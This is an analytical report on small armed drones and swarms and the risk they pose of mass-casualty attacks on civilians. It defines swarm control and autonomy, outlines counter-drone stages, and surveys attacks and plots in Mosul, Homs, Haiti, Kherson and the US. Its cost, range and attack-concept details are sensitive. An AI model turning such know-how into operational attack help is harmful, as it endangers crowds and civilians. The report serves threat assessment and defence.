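# Swarms of small armed drones and the risk of mass-casualty attacks on civilians

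## What is a small armed drone, and what makes a group of them a swarm?

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board, flown by a remote pilot or its own software. A small drone is one that a single person can carry and launch. Most are multi-rotors, which have light frames and four or more propellers, and people use them to film weddings, inspect roofs and survey fields. Armies in Ukraine fly armed ones in very large numbers, and militant groups have flown them since at least 2016. Police and governments far from any front line therefore have to consider whether one person or a small group could use several at once to kill many civilians.

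Official documents rarely use the word "drone". The International Civil Aviation Organization prefers "unmanned aircraft system", or UAS, because it covers the operator, the controller and the radio link as well as the aircraft. Equipment that detects or stops drones is called "counter-UAS", or C-UAS. The European Commission, however, settled on "drone" and "counter drone" in October 2023, as Townsend-Drake notes in *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban Environments* (2024), a guide for city authorities.

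### One word for very different aircraft

The word "drone" covers many kinds of machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in an essay on FlaglerLive, compare them to species with a common ancestor, because they now have little in common in cost, range or use. A news report about "a drone attack" may refer to any of them.

The largest armed drones are military aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper, which carry guided missiles and fly long distances. They are far too expensive for a private budget. In 2020, the US Air Force suggested a price of $2 million to $20 million each even for a newer class that commanders could afford to lose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

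The next type is the long-range one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, a speed of 185 kilometres an hour and a range of 2,000 kilometres, according to Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026). It is roughly a very cheap cruise missile. Horowitz and Kahn put its price at $20,000 to $50,000, compared with $2 million for an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Russia fires its own version at Ukrainian cities. Tehran supplied the militias that have flown Iranian drones against American bases, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell's *Countering the Swarm* (2025).

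Small drones cost far less. Townsend-Drake found reliable consumer models for under £100. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot flies using live video from its camera, can cost a few hundred dollars, and one battlefield variety has a range of about 20 kilometres. Many FPV drones are also one-way attack drones, a label that often causes confusion because it covers both machines that fit in a rucksack and machines that need a launcher and cross borders. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* considers three kinds of drone that extremist groups might adopt: two small ones, consumer camera drones and FPV racers, and Shahed-type aircraft.

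"Small" also has a legal meaning, which varies between rules. The US Department of Defense sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Most American rules define a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), but the Pentagon's counter-drone policy includes drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms). The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that the groups are too broad and don't account for how autonomously an aircraft can fly. A figure for "small drones" in an American military document may therefore include aircraft too heavy for one person to lift.

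### Three ways to fly several drones

A multi-drone attack uses several drones at once, whether or not they communicate with each other. In the simplest method, each aircraft has its own pilot, and people coordinate the attack by talking or by agreeing on a time. When Turkish drones struck a Syrian military convoy, press reports called them a swarm, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that operators were flying each aircraft by remote control.

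This method is limited more by the number of pilots than by the number of drones. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) observe in *Swarming Terror* that anyone can order fifty drones online, but somebody then has to fly them, and most terrorist cells have only a few members. They cite an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that performance collapses when one operator tries to handle more than about four drones at once.

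In pre-programmed flight, software flies each drone along a route that someone planned in advance, so no pilots are needed. Most drone light shows work this way, and a thousand drones can draw a bird in the sky without reacting to one another. But the plan cannot adjust itself if the wind rises or something moves. In January 2018, 13 armed drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* compares them to wind-up toys because they could not cooperate, though many accounts called them a swarm. Russia reported no injuries. The group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed a missile launcher, but Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, could find no support for this.

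Kallenborn calls both of these methods "drones en masse". He defines a swarm as several drones that share an objective and change their behaviour in response to what they communicate to one another. The definition does not depend on the number of drones or the distance between them, so members of one swarm may be miles apart.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, break the process into a loop that every member repeats throughout the flight:

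1. The drone reads its sensors to find its own position and speed.
2. It sends those values to the other members and receives theirs.
3. Its software works out the differences, such as the distance to each neighbour and how fast the gap is changing.
4. From those differences and the aim of the flight, it computes its own next movement.

In the last step, the software balances reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying with the group. It turns each aim into a push in some direction and combines the pushes. If a tower stands in front of one drone, one push takes the drone around the tower, while another draws it back towards its neighbours, perhaps straight at the tower. The designer has to weight the pushes so that avoiding a collision takes priority when necessary, and Yao and colleagues show in simulation that popular algorithms can get this wrong.

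Each drone in a swarm can do its own computing, or a ground station or lead drone can direct the others. If the swarm depends on a central controller, losing it can stop the whole swarm. When control is distributed, the remaining drones can adjust to a loss. Another drone might take the missing one's place, Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief.

Other sources define a swarm differently from Kallenborn. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a swarm as at least three drones that cooperate with little human attention, and includes pre-programmed flight among the methods of control. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), an article by Haider and Schmidt for the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, is broader still and allows a swarm whose members all have human pilots. Haider and Schmidt argue that one broad definition, to which each profession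 adds its own requirements, should cause less confusion than a dozen narrow ones. An essay in War on the Rocks is much stricter and requires a system with no central controller and no lead drone. Kallenborn is not quite consistent in applying his own definition. He gives the thousand-drone display at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of what linked drones can do, but GAO describes such displays as preplanned, and his definition excludes preplanned drones.

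The most useful definition for judging a threat lies between these extremes. Under it, drones form a swarm if they exchange information and adjust to one another without a pilot for each, even if one drone leads. The distinction would matter little to a crowd attacked by thirteen drones on fixed routes, but it affects what attackers need and what defenders can do. In 2020, Kallenborn argued that ordinary commercial drones can easily fly en masse, but that making them communicate and adapt is a serious technical challenge, especially for groups without a state behind them. He knew of no true swarm in combat at the time, but companies have since supplied swarm software to Ukraine's forces. Swarms also have a weakness that separate drones lack, because a defender may be able to disrupt the messages between them.

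### Autonomy is a separate property

A drone is autonomous to the degree that it performs tasks without a person. The most basic level is stabilised flight, in which onboard electronics adjust the speed of each motor many times a second to keep the aircraft level. Hardly anyone could fly a multi-rotor without these electronics. Many consumer models can also navigate by holding their position, following a route or steering around an obstacle. A more capable drone can follow an object that a person has selected in its camera image.

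Terminal guidance uses the same ability in a strike. A person chooses the target, and software keeps the drone on it even if the radio link fails. InternetUA's retelling of a Bloomberg report (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. The operator marked five spots on a tank in the picture from the lead drone and pressed a button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosive then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each to its own spot.

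At the top of the scale, software selects the target. Kallenborn reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that both move and choose targets without a person. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, on the border with North Korea, does not meet this definition because it can select a target but cannot move. He imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic ice that is harmless until someone adds wheels and it reaches a research station.

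A group of drones can have any of these degrees without being a swarm. A hundred drones could each pick a target without exchanging a message. Conversely, Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian operations in which drones share information and divide up the work while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to strike. Fink and Westlake develop such software, so they have an interest in presenting it as both effective and under control. The two properties combine as follows.

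| | A person selects the target | Software selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Drones do not exchange information** | Piloted FPV drones; the pre-programmed attack in Syria | Many self-targeting drones, each acting alone |
| **Drones exchange information and adjust** | The operations that Fink and Westlake describe | Kallenborn's "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms"; the fictional attack in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* |

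Large swarms tend to fall towards the bottom right of the table, because a swarm is meant to reduce the number of operators needed. "If you have one pilot per robot, you've defeated the purpose," says a researcher in George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026), whose team wants one or two people to manage hundreds of robots. Having an operator approve every strike would slow a large swarm down, and Kallenborn expects that a massive swarm would probably have to choose its own targets. There is much less need for this with five or ten drones.

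### The stages of defence

A counter-drone system has to get through several stages, which military writers call a kill chain.

- **Detect:** a sensor, such as a radar, a camera, a microphone or a radio receiver, picks up something in the air.
- **Track:** the system follows the object's position, speed and direction.
- **Identify:** people or software establish whether it is a drone at all and, if so, whether it is hostile.
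- **Decide:** somebody with the authority to act chooses whether to intervene, and by what means.
- **Stop:** the defenders disable, divert, capture or destroy the drone, then check that it worked and try again if it did not.

Pettyjohn and Campbell, who divide the sequence slightly differently, write that all of it usually has to happen within minutes and that detection is often the hardest part. They cover American forces overseas and leave out defence inside the United States, where many agencies share the task and the law restricts what each may do. Their stages therefore apply to a city more readily than the weapons they describe. A primer from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) reviews, instead lists "detect, deny, disrupt, defeat, and discipline", partly to correct the idea that defence simply means shooting drones down.

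The defence must go through the sequence separately for each extra drone. Saturation is the point at which drones arrive faster than the defence can deal with them, and an attacker can reach it with or without a swarm.

### What counts as mass casualties

In this report, a mass-casualty attack is one that kills or injures dozens of people or more. There is no agreed figure, and writers choose a threshold to suit their purpose. A historian of terrorism may count only the dead, while an emergency planner may ask whether the injured outnumber the ambulances and hospital beds, which takes far fewer victims in a small town than in a capital. Two sources can therefore agree about what drones can do but disagree about whether they could cause "mass casualties", because they define the term differently.

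The related term "weapon of mass destruction" also has no settled definition. Kallenborn cites the scholar Seth Carus, who counted 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some are based on the type of weapon and others on its effect, and a definition based on effect alone would include the airliners used on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn treats any numerical threshold for mass harm as arbitrary and offers none. He writes that ten thousand heavily armed drones would pass almost any threshold, while a single drone with a light weapon would pass no meaningful one. Anyone estimating casualties therefore has to specify how many drones an attacker has and what they carry.

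## Have small drones already killed people at gatherings?

Small drones have killed people at gatherings several times, almost always in countries at war or close to it. In Haiti, quadcopters flown for the government have killed dozens of people in a single operation. Other attacks on crowds involved much larger military drones. In the best-known case, in Syria, nobody has publicly established what aircraft the attackers used. Size matters because a private group could buy a quadcopter but would struggle to get a military drone.

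### Islamic State over Mosul

Islamic State, the jihadist group that once ruled much of Iraq and Syria, was the first to use shop-bought drones on a large scale. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief on extremists and drones, describes how the group used consumer quadcopters for scouting, filming and small-scale bombing. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded near Mosul, killing two Kurdish fighters who had brought it down and picked it up. By early 2017, its pilots were dropping small bombs on Iraqi soldiers and on districts of Mosul that the army had retaken.

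Few of these bombs killed many people. The worst day in the records of Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles civilian deaths from press reports, was 11 February 2017. *Thirteen by bombs in north Mosul* lists 13 dead that day, including women and a child, but they died in four neighbourhoods, so the figure probably combines several strikes. The project also recorded two deaths on 10 February, when bombs hit houses and a family's funeral, four civilian deaths on 13 February, and three women killed at a market on 18 February, for a total of 22 deaths in nine days. Three of the four entries rest on a single press report, and others may be missing.

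Injuries were far more common than deaths. A surgeon at one Mosul hospital told Middle East Eye that at least ten people wounded by drones arrived every day. Most survived because the bombs were small, though many had severe shrapnel wounds to their legs. Medics in the city treated hundreds of such patients in a fortnight. The drones caused many casualties over several weeks, but there is no good evidence that any single attack killed or injured dozens of civilians.

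### Two disputed massacres: Homs and Maungdaw

On 5 October 2023, explosions hit a graduation ceremony at the military academy in Homs, a city in central Syria then under government control. Hundreds of cadets and about 2,000 civilians, mostly their relatives, were there. The formal part had just ended and senior officials had left. The UN's commission of inquiry on Syria established these facts in the Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024).

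The reported death tolls range from 63 to 116. The Syrian Health Ministry first announced 81 dead and 239 injured, according to DW. By the next morning, state media put the toll at 89 dead, including 31 women and five children, and 277 injured, according to AFP's *Syria buries dead after military academy drone attack* (2023). The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted 112 dead according to Arab News' *Syria buries dead after military academy drone attack* (2023), or 116, including 30 civilians, according to DW.

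The lowest figure, 63, comes from the UN commission and counts only deaths it could verify itself. Syria did not let the commission's investigators into the country, so this figure is best read as a minimum. The commission verified 37 civilian deaths, more than the Observatory counted in its higher total, so the early counts evidently did a poor job of separating civilians from other victims. All of these tolls exceed the threshold for a mass-casualty attack.

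Much less is certain about the weapon. The commission found that there were at least two explosions and that most accounts pointed to armed drones. The Algemeiner's *Syria Bombards Rebel Areas After Drone Strike on Military Academy Kills Scores* (2023), based on Reuters reporting, reports that "several" drones hit the courtyard. The government published an edited video of the ceremony and its aftermath that did not show the explosions. Al Majalla's *Culpability over Homs drone attack shrouded in mystery* adds that officials released no pictures of drone wreckage, which might have shown what type was used. It also describes a "synchronised swarm", but in the loose sense, since there is no evidence that the drones exchanged information.

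Nobody claimed the attack. The government eventually blamed the Turkistan Islamic Party, a jihadist group in the rebel-held north-west, and used the attack to justify heavy bombardment of that region. Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*, writes that the attack was "widely understood" to be the work of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the strongest rebel group there, which overthrew the government in December 2024. The magazine Al Majalla doubts this, because the academy was about 100 kilometres from the nearest rebel position and its intelligence sources considered the rebels' drones too crude to fly that far. It thinks a launch from government-held territory is more likely, and notes that rival pro-government factions also had drones and motives.

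Who carried out the attack therefore affects what Homs proves about small drones. HTS had quadcopters, but it also built much larger fixed-wing drones with a longer range. If the drones came from rebel territory, they were almost certainly the larger kind, because a battery-powered quadcopter cannot fly 100 kilometres. If somebody launched them nearby, they could have been small. The published evidence doesn't prove that cheap drones massacred the crowd at Homs, although the attack is often cited as proof that they can.

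A less well-known attack took place in Myanmar on 5 August 2024. Rohingya families, members of a persecuted Muslim minority, had gathered on the bank of the Naf River near the town of Maungdaw, hoping to cross to Bangladesh. Survivors told Reuters that drones bombed the crowd, and their estimates of the dead ranged from dozens to more than 200. Most blamed the Arakan Army, a rebel force that was capturing the area. The Arakan Army denied responsibility and blamed the military and its allies. Some witnesses also described shelling, so it is unclear how many people the drones killed.

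### Haiti: small drones and dozens of deaths

The type of aircraft is much less in doubt in Haiti, where the attacker is the state. In March 2025, Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force to fight the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Vectus Global, a private military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, supports the task force, whose main weapon is a quadcopter carrying explosives.

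Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). That is an average of almost nine deaths per operation. The deadliest operation killed 57 people, according to ICTJ's *Human Rights Watch Details Deaths and Injuries of Police Drone Attacks* (2026).

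*Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights network RNDDH, describes some individual operations. On 4 May 2025, five drones killed at least 17 people and seriously injured 20 in Grand-Ravine, a gang stronghold. On 20 May, four drones killed at least 25 people and injured 40 in the same area. On 25 May, at least 30 people died and around a hundred were injured in Village-de-Dieu, where RNDDH does not specify the number of drones. RNDDH describes the dead in all three operations as gang members. Their membership matters a great deal to the law, but it makes no difference to what a few small drones can do to a group of people.

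These figures are rough. An "operation" may include several strikes at different places or times, and outsiders can rarely inspect a scene in gang territory. In October 2025, RNDDH put the number of gang members killed since March at just over 200, while UN reporting had already attributed at least 547 deaths to drones by 20 September. The Haitian totals are also suspicious because they include more dead than injured, whereas explosions usually injure more people than they kill, as at Homs. Wounded gang members probably avoid hospitals and go uncounted. Even if the true toll were half the reported 57, the operation would still count as a mass-casualty attack.

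A smaller strike, on 20 September 2025, drew the most attention. A gang leader known as Djouma was holding a birthday party in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood, and had invited local children to collect presents. At about 7:25 pm, a drone exploded where the children were waiting. A second hit the area set aside for music and dancing. Djouma survived and later arranged for many of the bodies to go to a morgue.

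RNDDH counted 16 dead, eight of them children, and at least four injured. *Ten children killed in ten days in Port-au-Prince* (Narayan, 2025), a UNICEF statement issued four days after the strike, reported at least six children and several adults killed. Human Rights Watch later counted nine dead, including three children, and at least eight injured, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. RNDDH's count is the most detailed, because its investigators interviewed relatives and named 14 of the victims, but there are doubts about some of these. One girl's mother told RNDDH that she found no bodies when she reached the place where neighbours said her daughter had died. On any of these counts, two small drones killed several children at a party, but the total number of victims was a little short of "dozens".

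Drones in Haiti have continued to kill and injure bystanders. The UN's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) attributes 39 deaths and injuries among ordinary residents to drones between July and September 2025. The figure rose to 69 in the first three months of 2026. Those 69 were victims of all the drone strikes in the quarter, according to the UN text quoted in Small Wars Journal, although the journal itself presents them as deaths from one strike on a gang leader's home. In the following quarter, BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, recorded that drones killed or injured nine people without gang links, six of them children.

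The Haitian task force had advantages that a terrorist cell would lack: state funding, foreign contractors, no police to evade, and the chance to try again after a failure. By March 2026, after a year of trying, it had not killed any of the country's best-known gang leaders in a drone strike. Its operations are good evidence of the harm small drones can do to people below, but not of how easily a new group could organise an attack.

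### Kherson: many strikes, few deaths in each

Russia has used small drones against civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro River in November 2022, which left the city within range of drone pilots on the opposite bank. From July 2024, the pilots attacked people on foot, on bicycles, in cars and at bus stops, as well as ambulances that came to help. Some of the drones were consumer quadcopters that dropped explosives, and others were first-person-view (FPV) drones that struck victims directly.

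The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds. It concluded that they were a coordinated policy and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, partly because the pilots could see on their video feeds who they were about to strike. Russian military channels had posted many such recordings online. By October 2025, the commission had extended its findings to about 300 kilometres of the river's right bank, with more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured. It added the crime of forcible transfer because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians. The commission could not settle Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, partly because Moscow gave it no access to the areas concerned.

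Most of the victims in Kherson died alone or in small groups. Each drone needed a pilot, and people there soon learned to stay indoors and avoid gathering in the open. A crowd in a city at peace would not have these habits. On 23 April 2025, a Russian drone struck a bus taking people to work in Marhanets, upriver from Kherson, killing nine and injuring more than 40. The regional governor said it was an FPV drone. If that is correct, one small drone has caused a mass-casualty attack under the definition used here.

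### Strikes by larger aircraft

Some of the deadliest drone attacks on gatherings have taken place in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that once shared power with it, since April 2023. On 19 September 2025, a strike on a mosque killed more than 70 people at dawn prayers in El Fasher, which the RSF was besieging. In early November, a strike on a funeral near El Obeid killed at least 40, according to the UN. On 4 December, strikes hit a kindergarten in the town of Kalogi and then the hospital where survivors had gone. The World Health Organization put the death toll at 114, including 63 children. Local officials and medical groups blamed the RSF for all three attacks.

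The first accounts of these strikes did not establish the type of aircraft. Both sides fly military drones with foreign support, and some models are far too large for one person to carry. The strikes show how vulnerable a crowd is to air attack, but they are weak evidence about small drones.

On 13 October 2024, a drone launched by Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese group, hit the dining hall of an army base near Binyamina, Israel, killing four soldiers and injuring about 60 people. One drone caused mass casualties because it reached a room full of people without setting off a warning. But it was a fixed-wing military model, in a class between a quadcopter and a Shahed.

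### How armed drones spread to other groups

Armed groups on several continents have taken up small drones since the fall of Mosul. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Later reports claimed that men linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that attacks rose before those reports, so the cartels did not need Ukrainian training to start using drones. The figures count attacks rather than deaths, and they include strikes on rivals and soldiers as well as villages. They show that the method spread quickly among criminals, but not that it has killed many people at once.

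Drone use does not always spread among armed groups, however. Human Rights Watch found no widespread use of drones by Haiti's gangs, even though the gangs have plenty of money and guns and have suffered drone attacks themselves.

In Colombia, guerrillas and dissident factions of the disbanded FARC rebel army drop explosives from drones on soldiers and police. In July 2024, an explosive dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy and injured several other people at a football pitch in the village of El Plateado. In August 2025, an attack that officials attributed to a drone brought down a police helicopter in the department of Antioquia, killing 13 officers. The attack killed so many because it hit an aircraft with people on board.

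African jihadist groups are also making more drone attacks. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026), an article in US Africa Command's magazine, cites a Moroccan think tank's count of more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, between September 2023 and June 2025. About 82 per cent of them, or roughly 25, took place between March and June 2025, compared with five or six in the previous year and a half. In late October 2025, Islamic State West Africa Province, the Islamic State branch around Lake Chad, used armed drones in four simultaneous assaults on Nigerian army positions. Five soldiers and 50 of the attackers died.

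In most of these battles, drones were only part of the attack. Solano includes an al-Qaeda affiliate's assault on a Malian base at Boulikessi, which killed more than 100 soldiers, but fighters on the ground also stormed the base. Hamas also combined drones with a ground assault when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Paterson and Khalil write that more than 100 modified commercial drones struck surveillance equipment along the border and dropped munitions on soldiers, first responders and civilians. The drones made the attack easier, but gunmen killed most of the roughly 1,200 people who died that day.

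Completed drone attacks far from a battlefield are rare, and the best-known ones were assassination attempts. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. This is the closest precedent for a strike on a public event in a country at peace. Nobody was killed and Maduro was unhurt, but the government reported seven injured soldiers. Paterson and Khalil link the attack to defectors from the Venezuelan military. In 2021, attackers sent armed drones to the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who also survived.

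### Who has caused mass casualties, and with what

The strongest evidence of mass casualties from small drones involves states. Haiti's task force has caused them with several drones in one operation, and Russia appears to have caused them with one drone at Marhanets. Rebels and militias have also killed or injured dozens at a time, but with larger aircraft or in attacks where the weapon or the culprit remains in dispute. There is no confirmed case of a criminal gang causing mass casualties with drones alone, or of a terrorist group causing them with drones outside a war. No one is confirmed to have carried out a mass-casualty attack on civilians with a true swarm.

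The categories in the table overlap. Islamic State was both a terrorist group and an army when it fought in Mosul, and several Colombian groups are both rebels and traffickers.

| Attacker | One drone | Several drones | True swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | Mass casualties at Marhanets, reportedly from an FPV drone; in Kherson, mostly a few victims per strike | Mass casualties in Haiti, from quadcopters | No confirmed attack on civilians |
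| **Rebels and militias** | Mass casualties at Binyamina, from a larger aircraft; 13 dead in the Colombian helicopter | Mass casualties at Homs and Maungdaw, with attacker and aircraft disputed; mass casualties in Sudan, with aircraft unidentified and the number of drones often unclear | None confirmed |
| **Criminal groups** | Many attacks in Mexico; no confirmed mass casualties from drones alone | No confirmed mass casualties from drones alone | None confirmed |
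| **Terrorist groups** | Usually a few victims per bomb in Mosul | 13 dead across north Mosul in one day; mass casualties on 7 October 2023 and at Boulikessi, but alongside ground assaults | None confirmed |

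## Who has planned drone attacks away from war zones, and what stopped them?

Police have stopped several planned drone attacks in countries at peace. In the best-documented cases, they learned of the plan from people, such as a worried mother or an FBI informant, rather than from drone-detection equipment. Some plotters wanted to use drones to bomb a target, while others wanted only to scout one before a shooting. The largest alleged plot was against a crowd at the White House in June 2026.

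### The alleged plot against the White House fight

On 14 June 2026, the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts promoter, staged UFC Freedom 250 on the South Lawn of the White House. President Donald Trump attended with about 4,300 other people, and another 85,000 watched from a nearby park, according to The Washington Times (2026). The event passed peacefully. Two days later, the Justice Department said that a group of men who had met online had planned to attack it. Almost all public information about the plan comes from prosecutors and the FBI, and their charging papers contain allegations, not findings.

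The investigation began on the evening of 10 June, when a woman in Danville, Ohio, called the police about her son, Tycen Proper, 19, who had been buying guns and talking to strangers online. Proper's father told officers that his son had quit his job, planned to meet the strangers that weekend, and had spent about $3,000 of graduation money on guns, ammunition, armour plates and camping gear. The family handed over the weapons, and sheriff's deputies took Proper to hospital because they thought he might kill someone. This account comes from *United States v. Falkner* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office's complaint against another defendant.

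The sheriff's office contacted the FBI the next day. Investigators found plans for an attack in group chats on Proper's phone. When agents interviewed him at a mental health centre, he allegedly admitted helping to plan it, and he confirmed this on 12 June after they read him his rights. The chats then led the FBI to the others.

The alleged plan was to use drones carrying explosives to make the crowd flee, then have snipers shoot "high value targets" among the people running away, according to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. Guns would therefore probably have caused most of the deaths. Altman (2026), in *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight Puts Drone Threat In The Spotlight*, points out that the plan did not depend on how accurately the drones flew or how much damage they did, because their presence alone might have caused a panic.

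Members found one another through a TikTok group called Vanguard of the Old, and those who seemed committed moved to encrypted chats. The main chat had about 19 members. Abraham Alvarez, 31, of Omaha, allegedly led the group under the name "Shepherd". Members were divided into four "tiers". The top tier would carry out the attack, the second would drive or fly drones, and the lower two would provide supplies and publicity.

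The suspects were angry about American support for Israel, the government's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and the water that data centres use. Proper told agents the attack was meant to "jumpstart" a revolution. Several suspects said they had not intended to do anything violent themselves, AP reported. Michael Thomas, 32, of California, described himself as the group's planner and adviser.

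On 9 July, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted eight men, aged 19 to 32, for conspiring to provide material support to terrorists and for conspiring to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official. The alleged targets included Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Elon Musk (Justice Department, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*, 2026). Prosecutors in Chicago separately charged a ninth man with obstruction, alleging that he removed the Signal messaging app from his phone after an FBI agent called him (Justice Department, *Chicago Man Arrested in Connection With Planned Violent Attack*, 2026).

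Proper and another defendant, Chandler Scaggs, 21, pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and the judge set their trial for 14 September. Scaggs's lawyer said there was a "significant disconnect" between the severity of the charges and his client's naivety and lack of sophistication, according to AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026).

### Did the group have a working drone?

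The court papers include much discussion of drones but no proof that anyone had an armed one. On 7 June, a week before the fight, Thomas allegedly wrote that the drones and explosives would cost $1,300 and asked everyone to contribute. Daniel Eskridge, 32, of Missouri, wanted five teams of three, each with a drone operator.

William Falkner, 21, of Washington state, joined the group's drone chat on the same day. He asked an acquaintance to 3D-print five drone frames within a week, but the acquaintance said he wasn't set up to do it. Falkner later told the group that somebody was printing the frames, though he still needed motors and other parts. Alvarez claimed to have one drone and to be working on more. He allegedly gave a 3D printer to Jordan Rincker, 28, of Missouri, so that Rincker could make them, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*.

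Falkner also boasted that he could fly more than 40 drones at once, but the complaint gives no evidence that he had ever done so. Cummings and Mitchell estimate that one operator can handle only about four, so software would have had to do nearly all of the flying.

When agents searched the homes of Thomas, Eskridge and Rincker, and Bryan Roa's home and vehicle in California, they found guns, ammunition and tactical gear. The Justice Department's lists of what they seized include no drones or explosives, but the department published no such list for Alvarez or Falkner, the two men who had made the boldest claims about drones. The lists therefore don't establish that the group had neither. The July indictment includes drones and explosives among the things the men conspired to provide, though people can conspire to provide something they don't yet have. Dominick Gerace, the US attorney in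 charge of the case, said the day after the indictment that the group had amassed weapons and was "looking at 3D printers for drones", according to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026).

Some of the dates are odd too. On 11 June, Thomas asked where to collect five drones and wrote that he thought seven days were left, although the fight was three days away. Several days after the fight, Falkner told a friend that his "work trip" was off because the police had arrested his "boss". The two men may have had a later date in mind, since Thomas spoke to investigators of further attacks after the first one, or they may just have been badly organised.

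It is also unclear whether the group still intended to carry out the plan by the weekend. A member in West Virginia told the FBI on 12 June that the group had called it off that morning. But prosecutors allege that Scaggs was still willing to take part after Proper dropped out of contact, and that he arranged another lift to Washington. Roa had set off from California, but his car broke down. He told agents that he had only wanted to protest. According to WFMD, he had told a relative that "something big" would happen in Washington.

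The mother's call led the FBI to the group's messages and most of its members. It probably prevented some violence, but it is much less certain that it prevented a drone attack. Gerace said it would never be clear what might have happened, but he thought it likely that at least one person was driving to Washington "to do something". A shooting was a more realistic danger than a drone attack because the men already had the guns.

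### Two cases with undercover agents

Preparation had gone further in Nashville, Tennessee, where Skyler Philippi, 24, planned to destroy an electricity substation. In June 2024, he told an FBI informant that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting at a YMCA. By July, he was telling a second informant about the effects of attacking the power grid. He decided that guns would not do enough damage to a substation, so he planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into it. His motive combined white supremacism with accelerationism, the belief that violence can hasten the collapse of society.

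Philippi built the drone himself and test-flew it, according to Nashville Scene. On 2 November 2024, he drove to the launch site with undercover FBI employees he believed were accomplices. Agents arrested him at the back of the vehicle with the drone switched on and a bomb beside it. The Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon of Mass Destruction* describes the bomb as "armed", which makes the attack sound closer than it was. ABC News' *Man arrested after federal officials say he sought to destroy Nashville power site* reported that the undercover employees had supplied what he believed were explosives, and Nashville Scene describes the pipe bombs as inert.

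In September 2025, Philippi pleaded guilty to attempting to destroy an energy facility and attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that in American criminal law includes ordinary bombs. His intentions are therefore much better established than those of the White House defendants. He could produce a drone that flew, but nobody knows whether he could have made a working bomb. He had bought some material to make his own, so he might have tried if the FBI had not offered him a substitute.

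In May 2025, prosecutors charged Ammar Said, 19, a former member of the Michigan Army National Guard, with planning a mass shooting at a military base near Detroit for Islamic State, according to the Justice Department's *Michigan Man Arrested and Charged with Attempting to Attack Military Base* (2025). His two supposed accomplices were undercover FBI employees who recorded their meetings. Agents arrested him shortly after he launched a drone for a last look at the base, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. If the allegations are true, he used the drone to study the site from a distance, and the attack itself would have relied on people with guns.

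### Plots in other countries

*Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes similar plots in Europe and Asia, and Paterson and Khalil add several more. The case closest to what worries city authorities is from Arizona, where police in 2024 arrested a teenager who allegedly planned to attack the Phoenix Pride parade with an explosive drone in the name of Islamic State. As early as 2011, the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American supporter of al-Qaeda, for plotting to fly three drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol.

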